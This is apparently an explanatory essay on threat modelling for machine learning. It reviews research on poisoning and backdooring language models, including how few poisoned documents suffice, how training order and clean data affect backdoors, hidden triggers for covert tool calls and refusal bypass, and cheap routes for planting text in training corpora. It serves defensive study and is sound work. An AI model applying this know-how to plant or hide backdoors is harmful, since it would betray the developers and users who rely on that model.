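# Threat modelling for machine learning systems: how training determines which attacks apply

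## Threat models and the basics of training

Threat modelling is a decades-old practice from computer security for deciding what to defend and how. Before choosing a defence, the people responsible for a system write down what they want to protect, who might attack it, what the attacker knows and can reach, and what obstacles the attacker faces. Machine learning complicates this because a training procedure derives the model's behaviour from data, whereas programmers write the behaviour of ordinary software line by line. An attacker can therefore target the data, the training procedure, or traces of the data that remain in the trained model. Which of these attacks could succeed depends a good deal on how the model was trained.

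### The parts of a threat model

Suppose a hospital further trains an existing language model on its own discharge letters so that doctors can use it to draft new ones. A threat model for this system has five parts.

The *asset* is whatever the hospital does not want to lose, such as the privacy of the patients in the letters, the accuracy of the drafts, the money it spent on the model or a working service. The attacker's *goal* is what the attacker wants to do to the asset. Security engineers usually sort goals under confidentiality (the attacker learns something secret), integrity (the attacker makes the system behave in ways its owner did not intend) and availability (legitimate users cannot rely on the service). *Knowledge* is what the attacker knows about the model's design, training data and defences. *Access* is what the attacker can interact with. A *control* is a measure to prevent,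 detect or limit an attack, such as a filter that removes patients' names from the drafts.

An attacker's knowledge of a system and access to it can vary independently. A rival firm may know the model's architecture from a published paper but have access only through the chat window, while a clerk who can add letters to the training set may know nothing about neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), grades knowledge separately from access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond the answers to queries. Grey-box attacks cover the range between.

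A claim that the hospital's model "does not leak" means little until all five parts of the threat model are specified. The name filter may stop a curious colleague who can only type questions, but it won't stop a contractor who has copied the model file and runs it at home, because the filter is not part of that file.

The last part, the control, also needs testing against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with the control in mind. Many controls that look strong against earlier attacks fail against adaptive ones. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 published defences in this way. Those defences were against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model misclassifies them, but the problem is not limited to them. No widely used learning algorithm comes with the kind of security proof that cryptographers can give for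 some of their methods, so the evidence for most defences in the field is that they have worked so far.

### Three catalogues of attacks

Several organisations have classified the known attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early academic scheme by Huang and colleagues, which classifies attacks by whether the attacker can influence the training data, which security property the attack violates, and whether it targets particular inputs or performance in general. The schemes practitioners now encounter are larger.

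The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for the part of the older triad that most security engineers call "confidentiality", and they include the theft of a model's weights in it, even though such theft need not affect anyone's privacy. For generative systems they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker wants the model to produce something that its owner has tried to prevent, such as help with a crime.

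MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques grouped by what an intruder does in the course of an operation. The July release has 16 of these groups, called tactics, including reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, exfiltration and impact. MITRE models ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional intrusions, and draws the entries from observed attacks and from demonstrations by security teams. Each technique has a maturity label such as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". The catalogue is growing quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project, and a move to monthly releases.

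Microsoft's guidance is older and takes the form of a design review. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) tells reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised the training data. It asks them, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" It also asks whether the team could roll back to an earlier version of the model and whether the model trains on what users submit. It then lists threats, with mitigations and a severity rating for each. Targeted data poisoning, in which someone adds or alters training examples to change the model's behaviour on chosen inputs, gets the highest rating, "Critical".

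The catalogues do not always agree on what counts as a security issue. Marshall and colleagues call membership inference (deciding whether a given record was in the training data) a privacy issue instead, and assign the response to a different team. Vassilev and colleagues class it with the other attacks, and point out that membership alone can be sensitive, as when the training data come from a study of patients with a rare disease. It would help the hospital to decide which view it takes before an incident occurs.

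All three are useful for making sure that nobody has forgotten an attack. They are much less useful for deciding whether an attack threatens one particular model, although readers easily take them that way. The reasoning then goes roughly like this:

1. Attack X succeeds against models of this kind when the attacker has access Y.
2. The people who might attack this system have access Y.
3. So this system is open to X and needs a control against it.

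The weak point is the phrase "models of this kind" in the first premise. The catalogues classify models by type and attackers by access. They seldom account for how often a record appeared in training, how late it appeared, or what training followed, and two models of the same type can differ in all of these. ATLAS's maturity labels describe a technique's general history, and Microsoft assigns severity by class of attack, regardless of the training schedule.

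Real incidents collected by Vassilev and colleagues show that updating a model after release can expose it to poisoning by ordinary users. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, on Twitter, and users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail in an attempt to corrupt its spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, somebody submitted many near-copies of a ransomware family until the system misclassified it. In each case the attackers created their poisoned data after the model's release and relied on its owner to keep updating it with new input, which let ordinary users add to the training data. If the owners had frozen the weights at launch, the same inputs would not have changed the model.

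The NIST taxonomy does contain remarks of this sort, on continuous updating, memorisation (the encoding of specific training sequences in the weights) and model size. But they are scattered, and a reader needs some account of training to connect them.

### How training changes the weights

The models discussed here are large formulas with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Large language models have billions of them. The weights and the formula's fixed structure together determine what the model outputs for any input.

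Training needs a score, called the *loss* L, for how wrong the model is on an example. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

The *gradient* of the loss, ∇L, lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves each weight the other way:

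w ← w − η∇L

The number η is the *learning rate*, which sets the length of the step. Each application of the rule is a gradient step. In practice the training program averages the gradient over a *batch* of examples, so one record in a large batch contributes only a small part of the step. One complete pass through the data is an *epoch*. The program normally shuffles the data and takes the batches in random order, hence the name stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Because of the shuffle, an attacker who slips a record into the data usually cannot choose when the program will train on it.

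Many training runs add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. In its simplest form, the update rule becomes w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L, where λ is a small number that sets how strongly the weights shrink. A weight then drifts towards zero once the training examples no longer produce a gradient for it.

The update rule treats honest and planted records the same way. An attacker who controls some of the data therefore has some influence over ∇L, which raises the question of how much of that influence remains after the model trains on other records.

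### One record in a two-weight model

A model small enough to work by hand shows the main effects. It scores messages for urgency and looks at just two words. Let x₁ be 1 if the message contains a common word and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ do the same for a rare word. The predicted score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For a message whose true score is y, take the loss to be half the squared error, ½(prediction − y)². The gradient is then

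∇L = (prediction − y) · (x₁, x₂)

This line means that a larger error makes a larger step, and that a weight changes only if its word is in the message.

Both weights start at 0, η is 0.5, each batch is one message, and there is no weight decay. Record A contains both words and has a true score of 2. The model predicts 0, so the error is −2 and the gradient is (−2, −2). The step subtracts half the gradient, so the weights become (1, 1) and the model now scores A at 2. The next three messages are ordinary ones that contain only the common word and have a true score of 0. On the first, the model predicts 1, the gradient is (1, 0), and w₁ falls to 0.5. The second and third each halve w₁ again. The table continues for two more steps.

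| Step | Message (x₁, x₂), true score | w₁ | w₂ | Score the model would give A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: (1, 1), 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | ordinary: (1, 0), 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | ordinary: (1, 0), 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | ordinary: (1, 0), 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 5 | correction: (1, 1), 0 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 6 | ordinary: (1, 0), 0 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

If A had not been in the data, both weights would have stayed at 0, so the values in the two weight columns are due entirely to A. (The later messages have true scores of 0 to keep the arithmetic simple. With other scores, the gap between a run with A and a run without it would shrink in the same way.) After step 4, one eighth of A's influence on the common word's weight remains. Its influence on the rare word's weight is undiminished, because no later message contained that word.

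In step 5, somebody who has noticed the odd score tries to repair the model by training it on a message with A's two words and the true score of 0. The model now scores that input at 0, but only because the two words' weights have become equal and opposite, so they cancel when both words appear. A message with the rare word alone would still score 0.44. Training on one more ordinary message, which doesn't come from an attacker, then raises the score for A's input back to 0.22.

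Changing the schedule changes the outcome, with the same four messages as in steps 1 to 4:

- If A comes last instead of first, the three ordinary messages have nothing to undo, and training ends with A's score at 2 instead of 1.125.
- If all four messages go into one batch, A's gradient counts for a quarter, and the weights end at (0.25, 0.25).
- If the run lasts a second epoch in the original order, the second step on A lifts the rare word's weight to about 1.44. Over many epochs that weight approaches 2 and the common word's weight approaches 0, so the model holds A's entire score in the one place that ordinary messages never disturb.
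- Weight decay with λ = 0.02 multiplies both weights by 0.99 at every step. Over 100 further steps without the rare word, it would leave about 37% of the rare word's weight.

The order effect carries over to real models, at least in direction. In *Position*, a paper arguing that researchers should study how training unfolds instead of treating models as finished objects, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) state that data used later in training has more influence on a model's behaviour. The effect of the rare word has a counterpart in federated learning, where many clients train one model together by sending in updates. Vassilev and colleagues report, as one would expect from the arithmetic, that such a model forgets most backdoors (behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is in the input) if the attacker's clients stop taking part regularly, and that a backdoor lasts longer when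 the attacker places it in the weights that the model uses least.

However, researchers cannot use the arithmetic to calculate how much of a record survives in a given language model. They have to measure it, because no word has its own weight, nearly every text changes a great many weights, and the size of each step depends on all the steps before it.

### From pretraining to deployment

For most language models, "later records" means whole further stages of training. Vassilev and colleagues use the pipeline of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, as their example. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token on a huge quantity of raw internet text. *Post-training* begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a much smaller set of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the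 developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones with a high predicted reward more likely. Every stage applies some version of the same update rule, and each stage after pretraining starts from the previous stage's weights.

Different people can influence the data at each stage of training. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights could need 11 trillion tokens of text for efficient training. That is too much for anyone to read, and developers scrape it from wherever they can. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so a person who buys a lapsed domain on the list can change what the next developer downloads. Fine-tuning and preference data come from a smaller group of contractors and users. An attacker in this group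 has far fewer examples to hide among, but their examples arrive late in training. Experiments that vary the number of poisoned examples can test whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples.

After post-training, the developer tests the model and deploys it, either by publishing the weights or by keeping them on its own servers and answering queries. Training often continues after deployment. A second company, such as the hospital with its letters, may fine-tune the model for its own purpose and inherit whatever the earlier stages put into it. Some owners keep updating a model on what its users type, as Tay's owner did.

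Developers rely heavily on later training stages to correct earlier ones, a practice Biderman and colleagues object to. They cite work in which further fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, the same pattern as step 6 in the table. Theirs is a position paper, and one example does not show that all such repairs are easily undone, but it does show that testing a model right after a repair can give misleading results.

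### What each kind of access permits

Vassilev and colleagues tie each attack to the capability it requires. For the threats that depend on training, their capabilities reduce to four kinds of access. (A fifth, control over documents that the model reads while in use, permits prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email hijack the model. It leaves the weights as they are.)

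| Access | What the attacker can do | Attacks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add or alter examples, sometimes their labels too | Data poisoning; backdoors, if the trigger can also reach the model's input later |
| Training process | Change the training code, the random numbers or the weights themselves before delivery | Model poisoning; backdoors that need no poisoned data |
| Queries | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with probabilities | Membership inference; training-data extraction (recovering memorised text); model extraction (recovering the parameters or reproducing the behaviour); prompts that get round the model's refusals |
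| Weights | Read, run and retrain a private copy | Stronger, white-box forms of the query attacks; removal of refusals by fine-tuning; release of an altered copy to others |

An attacker can have several kinds of access, and one kind can lead to another. For example, an attacker who starts with only query access can, through successful model extraction, gain part of what they would have had by stealing the weights. Read access to the weights does not include write access, so a thief can do anything with a stolen copy but cannot change the model that the hospital's doctors are using.

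The table lists only what each kind of access makes possible. The effect of a poisoned example may disappear within a few thousand training steps or last until deployment, and a model trained on a patient's letter may retain no detectable trace of it or reproduce it word for word. Assessing each entry in the right-hand column therefore means identifying which facts about the model's training raise the threat and which lower it.

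## How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

An attacker could poison the hospital's training data by adding forged letters, so that the model later drafts letters with the wrong dose of a drug. If the wrong dose appeared only when the input contained a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters, the attacker would have planted a backdoor. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor.

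An attack's use of poison can be measured by the *poison count*, which is the number of poisoned examples, or the *poison rate*, which is their share of the training data. If 50 of the hospital's 10,000 letters are forged, the count is 50 and the rate is 0.5%. If the hospital then adds 90,000 genuine letters, the count is still 50 but the rate falls to 0.05%. The extra letters make the hospital safer if the attack's success depends on the rate, but not if it depends only on the count.

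The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on what counts as success. Most experiments plant a backdoor and measure the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Others test for a hidden trait, a general disposition that a model can pick up from examples that need not display it. Researchers can also measure how much worse the model gets at predicting ordinary text. Clean data affects these three outcomes differently, so a result about one may not apply to the others.

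An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports results for both one attempt and 32, which can differ widely. If a behaviour appears in 5% of attempts, it will appear at least once in 32 independent attempts about 81% of the time.

### The dilution argument

Many people's first thought is that large models must be hard to poison, because a few bad documents disappear in so much text. Spelled out, the argument is:

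1. To plant a behaviour, an attacker has to control some minimum share of the training data.
2. Developers train larger models on more data.
3. The amount of text that an attacker can place does not grow to match.
4. So larger models are safer from poisoning.

The second premise is true. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal after the model that popularized it, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter (weight). A model with 600 million parameters then needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion.

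Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data in a 2024 pretraining experiment. If that were the minimum share, an attacker would need roughly 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to poison the smaller model and 155,000 to poison the larger one. But as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. A fixed share was therefore also a fixed count, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered.

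### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the training corpus. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they repeated every combination with three random seeds.

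The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained an excerpt of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team chose this backdoor partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be measured at that stage, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse anything.

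They measured success by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a model choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They compared the text that a model generated with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, where the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The threshold for this behaviour therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and it did not move visibly as the models grew. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker who assumed the 0.1% threshold would have prepared about 600 times as many documents for the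 larger model as the 250 that sufficed.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, so their extra parameters might make up for any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data test this, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model. Attack success was again similar, but this range is much narrower than the roughly twentyfold range across the whole experiment, so the comparison between model sizes could still mask a small dilution effect.

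The two-weight model of the previous section suggests why clean text does so little to counter the poison. In that model, ordinary messages never changed the rare word's weight. Similarly, if a trigger occurs nowhere in the clean corpus, no clean document shows it followed by sensible text, so nothing in the corpus directly contradicts the poison, however large the corpus gets.

### Gradient steps, density and order

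Training 72 models is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their more detailed tests on Pythia, an open model family whose developers released intermediate checkpoints and the training code. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about halfway through pretraining, with poisoned examples added. In these tests, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

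The experiments varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth). In runs of 300 steps, with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, the attack success rate followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far. The amount of clean text in between made little difference.

The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into each batch. The team hypothesizes that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A batch here holds 1,024 examples and the model takes one step per batch, so about 1,000 poisoned examples are spread over ten steps at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. The team leaves the hypothesis for further work and expects the exception to matter little in practice,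 since an attacker with a few hundred documents in a web-sized corpus would rarely have two in the same batch.

The hypothesis fits another of their results. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo for the language switch, they varied the learning rate, which changes the length of each step. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, while at one sixteenth of that learning rate it took 90. If the attack's success depends on the steps taken on poisoned examples, the attacker should need more steps when each one is shorter.

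To test whether the timing of poisoning during pretraining matters, they also poisoned Pythia at three checkpoints, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. They kept the learning rate the same and trained each checkpoint on batches of only poisoned examples. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

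When the researchers continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed of the fall depended on how they had mixed in the poison. With one mixture, the rate fell faster at first than with another, but was higher after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three mixtures, so they did not draw a general rule. In the model poisoned near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, which means that each further drop takes several times as much clean training as the one before. Clean training also made that backdoor more precise. Strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off just after poisoning, but this soon stopped almost entirely. A backdoor planted early in training may therefore end up weaker but harder to notice.

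### Fine-tuning needs fewer examples, usually

The dilution argument is easier to test in fine-tuning, where each run takes far less compute. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. According to the curve they fitted to these runs, an attacker facing a hundred times more data needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. They warn that other formulas would fit their points equally well. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% success stayed between 50 and 90 over the same range of dataset sizes.

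Order mattered more here than in pretraining. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data. When they all came at the start, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards almost removed the backdoor. When they all came at the end, 100 poisoned examples worked well if the learning rate stayed constant. If the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training schedules, late poison was ineffective because the last steps were so small. Later data therefore has more influence only while the steps are still reasonably large.

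Twenty poisoned examples had some effect at the beginning of fine-tuning and none at the end, even with a constant learning rate. The researchers suspect that the clean fine-tuning in between somehow makes the behaviour harder to learn, but they say they have no good explanation.

The number also depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. *SilentCall* (2026) examines backdoors that make a model call a software tool without the user's knowledge. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and counts a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reaches 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when the poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is at least eight times what the language switch needed, although the models and success criteria differ. Across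 the same runs, success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

Some older results look more like thresholds on the share of poisoned data than on the number of poisoned examples. Rando and Tramèr reported in 2023 that poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data did not produce a backdoor that worked for all harmful requests. However, Souly and colleagues note that none of the earlier studies of post-training varied the mix of clean and poisoned data. In a dataset of fixed size, a 5% threshold is also a threshold on the number of examples. Reinforcement learning from preferences may behave differently, since the poison affects the language model only through a reward model, but nobody can tell from those numbers.

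### How far the count can be trusted

The evidence against the first premise is good for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but weaker for larger models and more complex backdoors. Producing gibberish and switching to German are easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data. They also leave open whether backdoors like theirs survive realistic post-training.

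Their largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, while the estimate mentioned earlier for a model with 520 billion weights was 11 trillion, about 42 times as much. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant over a twentyfold range of corpus sizes. It could plausibly stay constant over the next fortyfold range, but that is an extrapolation. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a suite of English-French language models, offers some support. Its developers planted triggers of three Latin words that switch the output from English to French or German. Each poisoned sample appeared once among trillions of tokens, and the developers report a high success rate on 1,000 documents that were not in the training data. This shows that a backdoor can be planted during a much longer training run, but not how few poisoned documents would have been enough.

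### When clean data strengthens the poison

So far, extra clean data has done little to stop an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it helps the attacker. Their main experiment concerns a hidden trait. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German and no words at all. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. (That a trait can pass from one model to another through unrelated data is known as subliminal learning.)

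A copy trained on 5,000 such lists never answered in German. The team then kept the same poisoned lists and added 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users. With these added, the name Michael became a trigger. The copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of those that mentioned another name or no name.

A larger dataset also means more training, so Clarke and colleagues tested whether the extra training alone could explain the result. They trained on just the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the large mixture took, and the rate stayed at 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones raised it to 4% at most. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when the data were all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison. In a second set of runs, the peak was at 35% poison and the rate at 30%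 poison was only 36.7%, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than its height.

The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. The team fine-tuned the same model on 600 questions from Michael about birds, answered with names that went out of use after the 19th century. The model then showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael on other subjects. When the team added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users got bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9%. The true rates are probably lower, because the language model that judged the replies marked too many as positive. The main human rater checked 220 replies that it had marked as positive, from another model in the same experiment, and agreed with only 55.5%.

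A cleaner test used a small image classifier. The poison consisted of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled as 7. After training on 500 of these, the classifier read 9.8% of patched digits from 5 to 9 (excluding 7) as a 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised that share to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 5 to 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%. Every run took the same number of training steps. In this case, though, the patch already worked on digits from 0 to 4 without any clean data, so the clean digits extended an existing backdoor to new inputs.

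### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues propose that clean examples help the model distinguish the trigger from the task. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so from these examples alone, the trait could be linked to either. Clean examples contain the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, which shows that the task is not responsible.

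They put this into a *ridge regression*, a regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which plays much the same part as weight decay. Let the full trait have size 1. Let t be the part of it that the fitted model ties to the task, and g the part that it ties to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the fit minimises

n_p(1 − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g²

The first term is small when t and g add up to 1 on the poisoned examples. The second is small when the task alone produces no trait. The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The last two terms are the penalty. The authors assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of the input, so making a trait depend on it takes a larger coefficient.

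Setting both derivatives to zero gives

n_p(1 − t − g) = (a + q·n_c)·t = c·g

Solving for g gives their formula:

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

An ordinary chat prompt may contain the name but doesn't contain the number task, so only g shows up in conversation. Here is what happens with a = 1, c = 20 and clean examples of exactly the same kind as the poison (q = 1):

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Tied to the task (t) | Tied to the trigger (g) |
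|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 19 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 199 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 199 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

With no clean data, training favours tying nearly all of the trait to the task, where a conversation never reveals it. Adding clean examples makes that solution less favourable, and the trait moves to the trigger. The last row shows that the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, since with only four, g can't exceed 1/6 however much clean data there is. If the clean data are unrelated to the poison (q = 0), g stays at 0.05.

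Record A in the two-weight model showed the same pattern. Training on it alone divided its score evenly between the two words, while training with ordinary messages over many epochs moved the whole score to the rare word.

Several of the experiments agree with the formula. The German answers disappeared when the team removed the names from all the examples, and the rate was 0% when they replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Among 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 raised the average peak rate to 21.3%, and 1,500 raised it to 78%.

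Other results don't fit the formula. Poison without clean data should never produce the trait, but 200,000 poisoned lists alone made a second model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, answer Michael in German every time. The formula also leaves out batch size, which affected the results. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 produced no German, while a batch size of 256 produced peaks of 24%, 2% and 24% in three runs.

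This seems to conflict with the idea that the number of training steps on poisoned data is what matters. Over ten epochs, a batch size of 16 spreads the 500 poisoned lists over about 4,800 steps, and a batch size of 256 spreads them over about 2,800, yet the attack did worse with more poisoned steps. Both findings may be right, because the two experiments involve different outcomes and different kinds of training, but the number of poisoned steps can't be the only factor. Dilution also worked to some extent in this experiment, since the rate for 500 poisoned lists fell when the team added so many clean lists that most batches contained no poison.

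Clarke and colleagues call their regression a simplified hypothesis. Apart from the image classifier, they used two small language models and, in nearly every run, trained only a small set of added weights. They did not test pretraining. Still, an owner who fine-tunes a model should take the result seriously, because fine-tuning data are often all of one kind. If every forged letter in the hospital's data came from one invented ward, the thousands of genuine letters from other wards would provide the contrast the regression describes. A reviewer who trained a test model on the suspicious letters alone and found nothing wrong would learn little about the effect of training on the full mixture.

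### Damage to the model as a whole

An attacker may simply want a worse model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this by pretraining pairs of language models, one on clean data and one with a share ε of its training tokens corrupted. Within a pair, the architecture, the number of tokens and the training schedule were the same. Their measure is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

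Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

They found that Δ is approximately C·ε^a, where C is a constant and the exponent a is not a whole number. Both C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

The exponent a determines how well dilution works. If a is 2, cutting the poison rate to a hundredth cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth. If a is 1, the damage falls to a hundredth, and if a is 0.5, only to a tenth.

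Textbook reasoning predicts an exponent of 2, and one weight is enough to see why. Suppose the clean loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the loss on the poison is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε)·½w² + ε·½(w − 1)²

The gradient is w − ε, so the weight settles at w = ε, where the clean loss is ½ε². The poison moves the weight in proportion to its share, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move barely raises it, and the increase grows with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of weights, provided the losses are smooth (specifically, analytic) and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum.

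Real training runs often stop before they reach a minimum, where the loss still has a slope. A small change in the parameters then changes the loss proportionally, which gives an exponent of 1. Neither stopping early nor reaching a minimum gives a fractional exponent, so something in language model training must violate the assumptions.

One candidate explanation for a fractional exponent is rare but important data. Consider a regression with many features, where a few clean examples have extremely large values and training clips such values at some level. A higher level keeps more of the rare clean signal but also lets more of the poison through. The best level depends on ε, which produces the fractional exponent. In one version of the model, each feature has only a handful of clean examples, so a single poisoned example can ruin a feature, and the exponent is 0.5 for a particular distribution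 of the extreme values. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, they outweigh the poison, and the exponent is 1 for the same distribution.

The authors acknowledge that the step from this regression to language models is the weak part. It relies on the hypothesis that stopping training after a finite time acts like the clipping level, and they don't expect the law to hold for arbitrarily small poison rates. They also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, so it would be a mistake to apply their formula to a poison rate of 0.00016%.

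The poison rate is therefore the natural measure for attacks on a model's overall quality. Clean data do protect the model from these attacks, though perhaps less well than one would expect from a smooth loss. The dilution argument is strongest here, but it fails when applied to backdoors.

### Getting text into the corpus

The third premise of the dilution argument was that attackers can't place enough text. Carlini and colleagues published the best-known study of this in 2023. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That exceeds the 0.1% that attackers supposedly needed, so the premise was doubtful even for people who measured poisoning as a share of the training data. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.27% would be some 700 million tokens,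 more than 1,600 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

Poisoning a dataset by buying lapsed domains on its list of web addresses, as described earlier, can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for about $60. That is about 40,000 of the dataset's roughly 400 million captioned images. The price doesn't necessarily apply to text datasets.

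Attackers can also try to poison training data by posting comments on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates the chance that a planted comment survives each stage between the web page and the finished training corpus, and multiplies these to get an overall chance of 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to comment on about 190,000 pages. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, to allow for a lower chance, and describes this as feasible with automated posting. The comments did not seem to make pages less likely to pass the quality filters.

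The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment were mostly poison, whereas a comment is usually a small part of a page about something else. I know of no reason to assume that 250 comments would be as effective as 250 documents, and the estimate does not test this. No one in these studies carried out an attack all the way from a public web page to a finished commercial model.

Souly and colleagues also conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger corpora offer more places to put text while the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly the same. They measured the number of examples needed, but whether a larger corpus gives attackers more openings depends on how developers collect the additional text. Crawling more of the open web does, while adding licensed books probably doesn't.

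An attacker does not need the web to reach the hospital's letters. A clerk with permission to add documents could place a hundred poisoned ones in an afternoon. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might similarly infiltrate the outside contractors who write fine-tuning data for developers, but that the practicality of this route is less well studied.

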